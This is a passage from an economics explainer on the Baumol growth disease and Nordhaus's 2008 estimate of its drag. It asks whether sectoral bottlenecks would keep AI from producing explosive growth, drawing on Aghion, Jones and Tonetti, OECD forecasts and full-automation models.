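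A later study by Hartwig covered ten European countries from 1970 to 2005. According to Hennessy and colleagues, he found that industries with weak productivity growth came to make up a larger share of the economy and slowed aggregate growth slightly. Hennessy and colleagues compared Europe's actual productivity growth from 1995 to 2020 with what it would have been if industries' shares had stayed at their 1995 levels. They found little difference for Europe as a whole or for individual countries.

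They suggest that industry shares changed less than in Nordhaus's much longer period. A drag would also be hard to see in their data. At the pace Nordhaus estimated, 25 years of structural change would produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the first and last industry mix, and an average loss of about 0.15 points. TFP was nearly flat in most of the countries, so changing the industry weights could make little difference. Their 16 sectors are also too broad to show shifts within manufacturing or health care, and they exclude construction, one of Nordhaus's examples of a stagnant industry.

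Hennessy and colleagues twice misstate Nordhaus's estimate as 0.05 percentage points a year, which makes their result look closer to his than it is. They give the correct figure, slightly more than half a point, in their introduction.

### Is the drag still growing?

Nordhaus's data show no sign that the shift was fading by 2001. Calculated growth over the whole period falls by 0.08 points when the 1959 shares are replaced with those of 1973, by another 0.24 points with the 1989 shares, and by another 0.17 points with the 2001 shares. The last two declines are both about 0.015 points per year. The consumption data and the European results suggest a slower shift since the mid-1990s, though neither uses the same industries and methods as the original calculation.

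Future growth depends partly on how people choose between services. In the two-industry example, spending keeps shifting to the stagnant industry because buyers have only one alternative and regard it as a poor substitute. Real services differ widely in productivity growth. If people can readily replace the slowest-growing services with faster-growing ones, for example by watching a recorded performance instead of attending a live one, the slowest will lose share of nominal spending as their prices rise. Growth could then settle well above the rate of the most stagnant industry, even if services as a whole continue to take a larger share of spending.

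## Does the result show that bottlenecks will prevent explosive growth from AI?

Economists usually define explosive growth as growth of 30 percent a year or more, about ten times today's rate. Nordhaus applied his 2008 result to this possibility in a paper on an economic singularity, first circulated in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021. He describes two ways cheap computing and AI could speed up growth, one through what people buy and the other through how firms produce. His 2008 result is evidence only about the first.

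On the demand side, growth rises if spending shifts toward the fastest-improving products. Nordhaus calls this "growth euphoria", the opposite of the growth disease. Aggregate growth still cannot exceed that of the fastest-growing industry, and the shift in spending can be slow. Information-processing equipment made up about 2.0 percent of consumer spending in 2000, and its relative price fell by about 10 percent a year over the following decade. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, its share would have risen to 2.6 percent, which is close to what happened. That increase adds only 0.06 percentage points to annual consumption growth.

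Growth without limit requires that firms can readily replace labour with computers and software in production (an elasticity of substitution above one). Nearly all income then eventually goes to the owners of computers and software, who can invest in more of them. Unlike concerts or haircuts, computers and software can also help to make more of the same. Nordhaus simulates an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive each year. Growth takes off after about 70 years, and wages soar even as workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. With an elasticity below one, growth per person in the same model falls toward zero, however fast computers improve.

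### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus looked for signs of the production route in American data that mostly end around 2014. He defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year. The table lists the six tests in his 2017 revision.

| What an approaching singularity should produce | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | About one: 1.08 for 1948–2014, or 0.66 if technology has a steady bias | Ambiguous |
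| Accelerating productivity | TFP growth of 1.0% a year in 2000–14, far below its peak in the 1950s | Negative |
| Rising share of income for capital | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000, which would take it to 80% around 2100 | Positive |
| Accelerating growth of capital relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, but more than a century from dominance | Positive |
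| Faster productivity growth in industries that use information technology, if statistics miss its progress | No broad acceleration | Negative |

These results describe the economy before modern AI. Even for that period, the negative productivity result is weaker evidence than it seems, because in Nordhaus's own simulation growth stays moderate for decades before it takes off. His estimates that takeoff is a century or more away come from extending past trends, so they don't account for a sudden change in what machines can do.

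### Weak links in production

Aghion and colleagues argue that bottlenecks could limit growth from AI. In their model, total output depends on many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. An essential task that remains scarce is a weak link that limits total output, however abundant the others become.

Suppose firms automate a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Each newly automated task raises capital's share of income. But machines also make the output of automated tasks plentiful and cheap, which lowers that share. In one simulation these effects balance. Growth settles at about 2 percent a year and capital earns around a third of income, even as the automated fraction of tasks approaches 100 percent.

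Aghion and colleagues cite Baumol's 1967 paper and Nordhaus's singularity paper, but not Nordhaus's 2008 test. Their conclusion depends on the elasticity they assume. They show that if it is one, automating only part of production and research can be enough for explosive growth.

To quantify the argument, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 and estimate that, in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They then simulate an economy in which research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research.

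If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13 percent above its old trend. For the next 75 years, this path is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of them.

One simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. Growth is already 4.2 percent a year when it starts in 2020, compared with 2 percent in the version based on private business. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always require people, the equations make income infinite around 2060, though in practice some physical limit would prevent this.

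The slow path depends on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By its estimates, the automated share in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti mention the Baumol cost disease but cite neither Baumol nor Nordhaus, so their forecast does not apply the 2008 result.

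As evidence for a low elasticity, they cite the share of income that goes to owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has become vastly cheaper and more abundant. If computers readily replaced other inputs, their share should have kept rising. Nordhaus's figures also suggest a low elasticity for hardware in recent years. The elasticity he calculates for computers falls from 1.33 in 1965–89 to 0.60 in 2000–15, but for software it was still 1.25 in the later period. AI needs both hardware and software, so this history does not settle whether its elasticity will be above or below one. Another limitation is that Nordhaus's calculation attributes every change in an asset's share to its price.

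### What if the progressive industry improved by 30 percent a year?

The earlier two-industry example, in which each industry starts with half of spending, shows how strong a bottleneck might be. If productivity in the progressive industry grows by 30 percent a year instead of 3, and the stagnant industry stays as it is, aggregate growth starts at 15 percent a year.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 20 years | Total output after 20 years (start = 1) | Limit on total output |
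|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.4% | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 9.6% | 5.5% | 7.1 | 16 |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 20 | None |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the economy's productivity can never exceed four times its starting level, even if the progressive industry's output becomes free. Faster progress only brings the economy to that limit sooner. Still, output grows 3.6-fold in 20 years, an average of more than 6 percent a year. So a bottleneck can prevent sustained explosive growth and still allow a boom far larger than anything in Nordhaus's data.

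The limit equals (1/b)^(1/(1 − σ)), where b is the stagnant industry's nominal share at the start and σ is the elasticity. It is very sensitive to b. If AI left only a tenth of the economy stagnant instead of half, the limit would be a hundredfold with an elasticity of 0.5 and ten-thousandfold with 0.75. The limit also applies only if the stagnant industry makes no progress. Steady progress there, however slow, would let total output rise forever.

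Part of the gain comes from workers who leave the progressive industry and double the stagnant industry's output. If they could not move, the limits for an equal split would be twofold instead of fourfold and eightfold instead of sixteenfold. Jones and Tonetti use a similar formula, in which other inputs stay where they are, to calculate how much output would rise if AI did all of today's cognitive work with infinite productivity. They assume this work accounts for a third of GDP. Output rises by less than a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3 and more than triples if it is 0.75.

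### Why Nordhaus's elasticity does not settle the matter

Nordhaus's regressions imply a price elasticity of demand of about 0.7 to 0.8, but we can't read the answer from the 0.75 row because his estimate describes how purchases from whole industries responded to relative prices. It reflects choices such as a family spending less on restaurants and more on groceries when restaurant prices rise. The bottleneck models depend on how well one task can replace another when a firm makes something. For example, a hospital can't make up for a shortage of surgeons by producing more diagnoses.

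The two elasticities can differ widely within one economy. Buyers may switch fairly easily between different industries' products even if every industry needs a fixed mix of tasks. Nordhaus's data also cover moderate price changes over several decades, so they are of little use for predicting what people would buy if some services became almost free within a few years.

Jones and Tonetti do not observe the elasticity between tasks either. They infer it from studies of how readily firms replace labour with capital. Some of that replacement is automation, in which a machine takes over a task from a person, so the elasticity between capital and labour should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. They therefore treat the first as an upper limit on the second. For the elasticity between capital and labour, they cite an analysis of many studies whose preferred estimate is 0.3, and other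 recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7.

Nordhaus reads the evidence on substitution between capital and labour differently. He lists elasticity estimates of 0.7, 1.2 and 1.25, and concludes that it is hard to find a consistent answer. This disagreement matters more for explosive growth than the precision of his 2008 coefficients, because his model produces a singularity if the elasticity is above one and stagnation if it is below one.

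### How large is the Baumol effect in forecasts for the next decade?

*Miracle or Myth?* (2024), an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, cites Nordhaus's 2008 paper for the growth disease. It estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual American TFP growth over ten years. The estimated gains are largest in fields such as finance and information services. In the less favourable scenarios, where demand is very inelastic and workers and capital cannot move between industries, this concentration reduces the total gain. Combining AI with robotics would spread the gains to manual work and weaken this drag.

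Their later estimates are higher. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 American industries and estimate up to 0.9 points of extra TFP growth. They find that the Baumol effect stays small if demand is sufficiently elastic or if workers and capital can move freely.

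The second condition matters because the growth disease is worse when workers cannot move between industries, as Filippucci and colleagues show in the paper's *Supplemental Appendix*. This may seem odd, since the disease involves workers moving into stagnant industries, but those workers produce more of what has become scarce. Suppose that the elasticity is 0.5 and productivity in one industry quadruples relative to another's. If workers can move, the first industry's nominal output halves relative to the second's. If they cannot, it falls to a quarter, because the first industry produces more and its price falls much further.

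These forecasts concern AI as a tool that speeds up existing work. The 2026 projections assume a 30 percent productivity gain in the tasks that AI affects, based on seven studies with experiments run between 2020 and 2023. Today's AI agents can complete many tasks with little help, so the assumption looks low. A small Baumol effect in these forecasts is also weak evidence about an economy where some industries improve a hundredfold and others hardly at all.

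### Could AI remove the bottlenecks?

The limits in the example hold only if the stagnant industry stays stagnant. Nordhaus classified industries by their productivity growth with the technology of 1948–2001, and AI could change which ones improve slowly. As a service becomes relatively more expensive, inventors also have more to gain from mechanising it or finding a substitute.

Jones and Tonetti's history supports this reply. They calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth since then. By this estimate, most of that growth came from using machines for work that people used to do. But they also name tasks they expect people to keep doing for several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. For some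 of these, customers may want a person even when a machine can do the job.

If machines eventually do every essential task, the limit disappears. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examine this possibility. Normally, adding machines to a fixed number of workers brings smaller gains each time. Under full automation, machines also supply the labor, so doubling them doubles output, and the economy can reinvest that output in more machines.

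In the model that Aghion and colleagues use for fully automated production, output growth equals g + s × A − δ, where A is output per unit of capital, g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output invested and δ is the depreciation rate. With Jones and Tonetti's values of 20 percent for investment, 5 percent for depreciation and 0.4 for output per unit of capital, growth starts at 5 percent if g is 2 percent, and takes about 70 years to reach 30 percent. If g is 10 percent, growth starts at 13 percent and reaches 30 percent in about 11 years. Full automation therefore removes the ceiling on growth, but explosive growth may still be a long way off if machines improve slowly. Automating research as well would make g rise, so explosive growth would come sooner.

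Aghion and colleagues point out that bottlenecks could persist despite even this. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, whereas power plants have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits. New ideas may also become harder to find, for machines as well as people. A superintelligent AI would then still have to wait for physical processes it could not speed up much.

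Measured GDP growth could also stay low without any bottleneck in production. The economist Philip Trammell argued in 2025 that new goods could have this effect even under full automation. GDP statistics weight each product's growth by its share of spending, and they largely miss the benefit people get when a product first becomes available. Suppose that output of all older products doubles in a year, but people already have nearly as much of them as they want and spend only 5 percent of their income on them. Those products add only about 5 percentage points to measured growth. If the rest of people's income goes to recent inventions whose output has not yet grown much, GDP may rise slowly while living standards improve very quickly.
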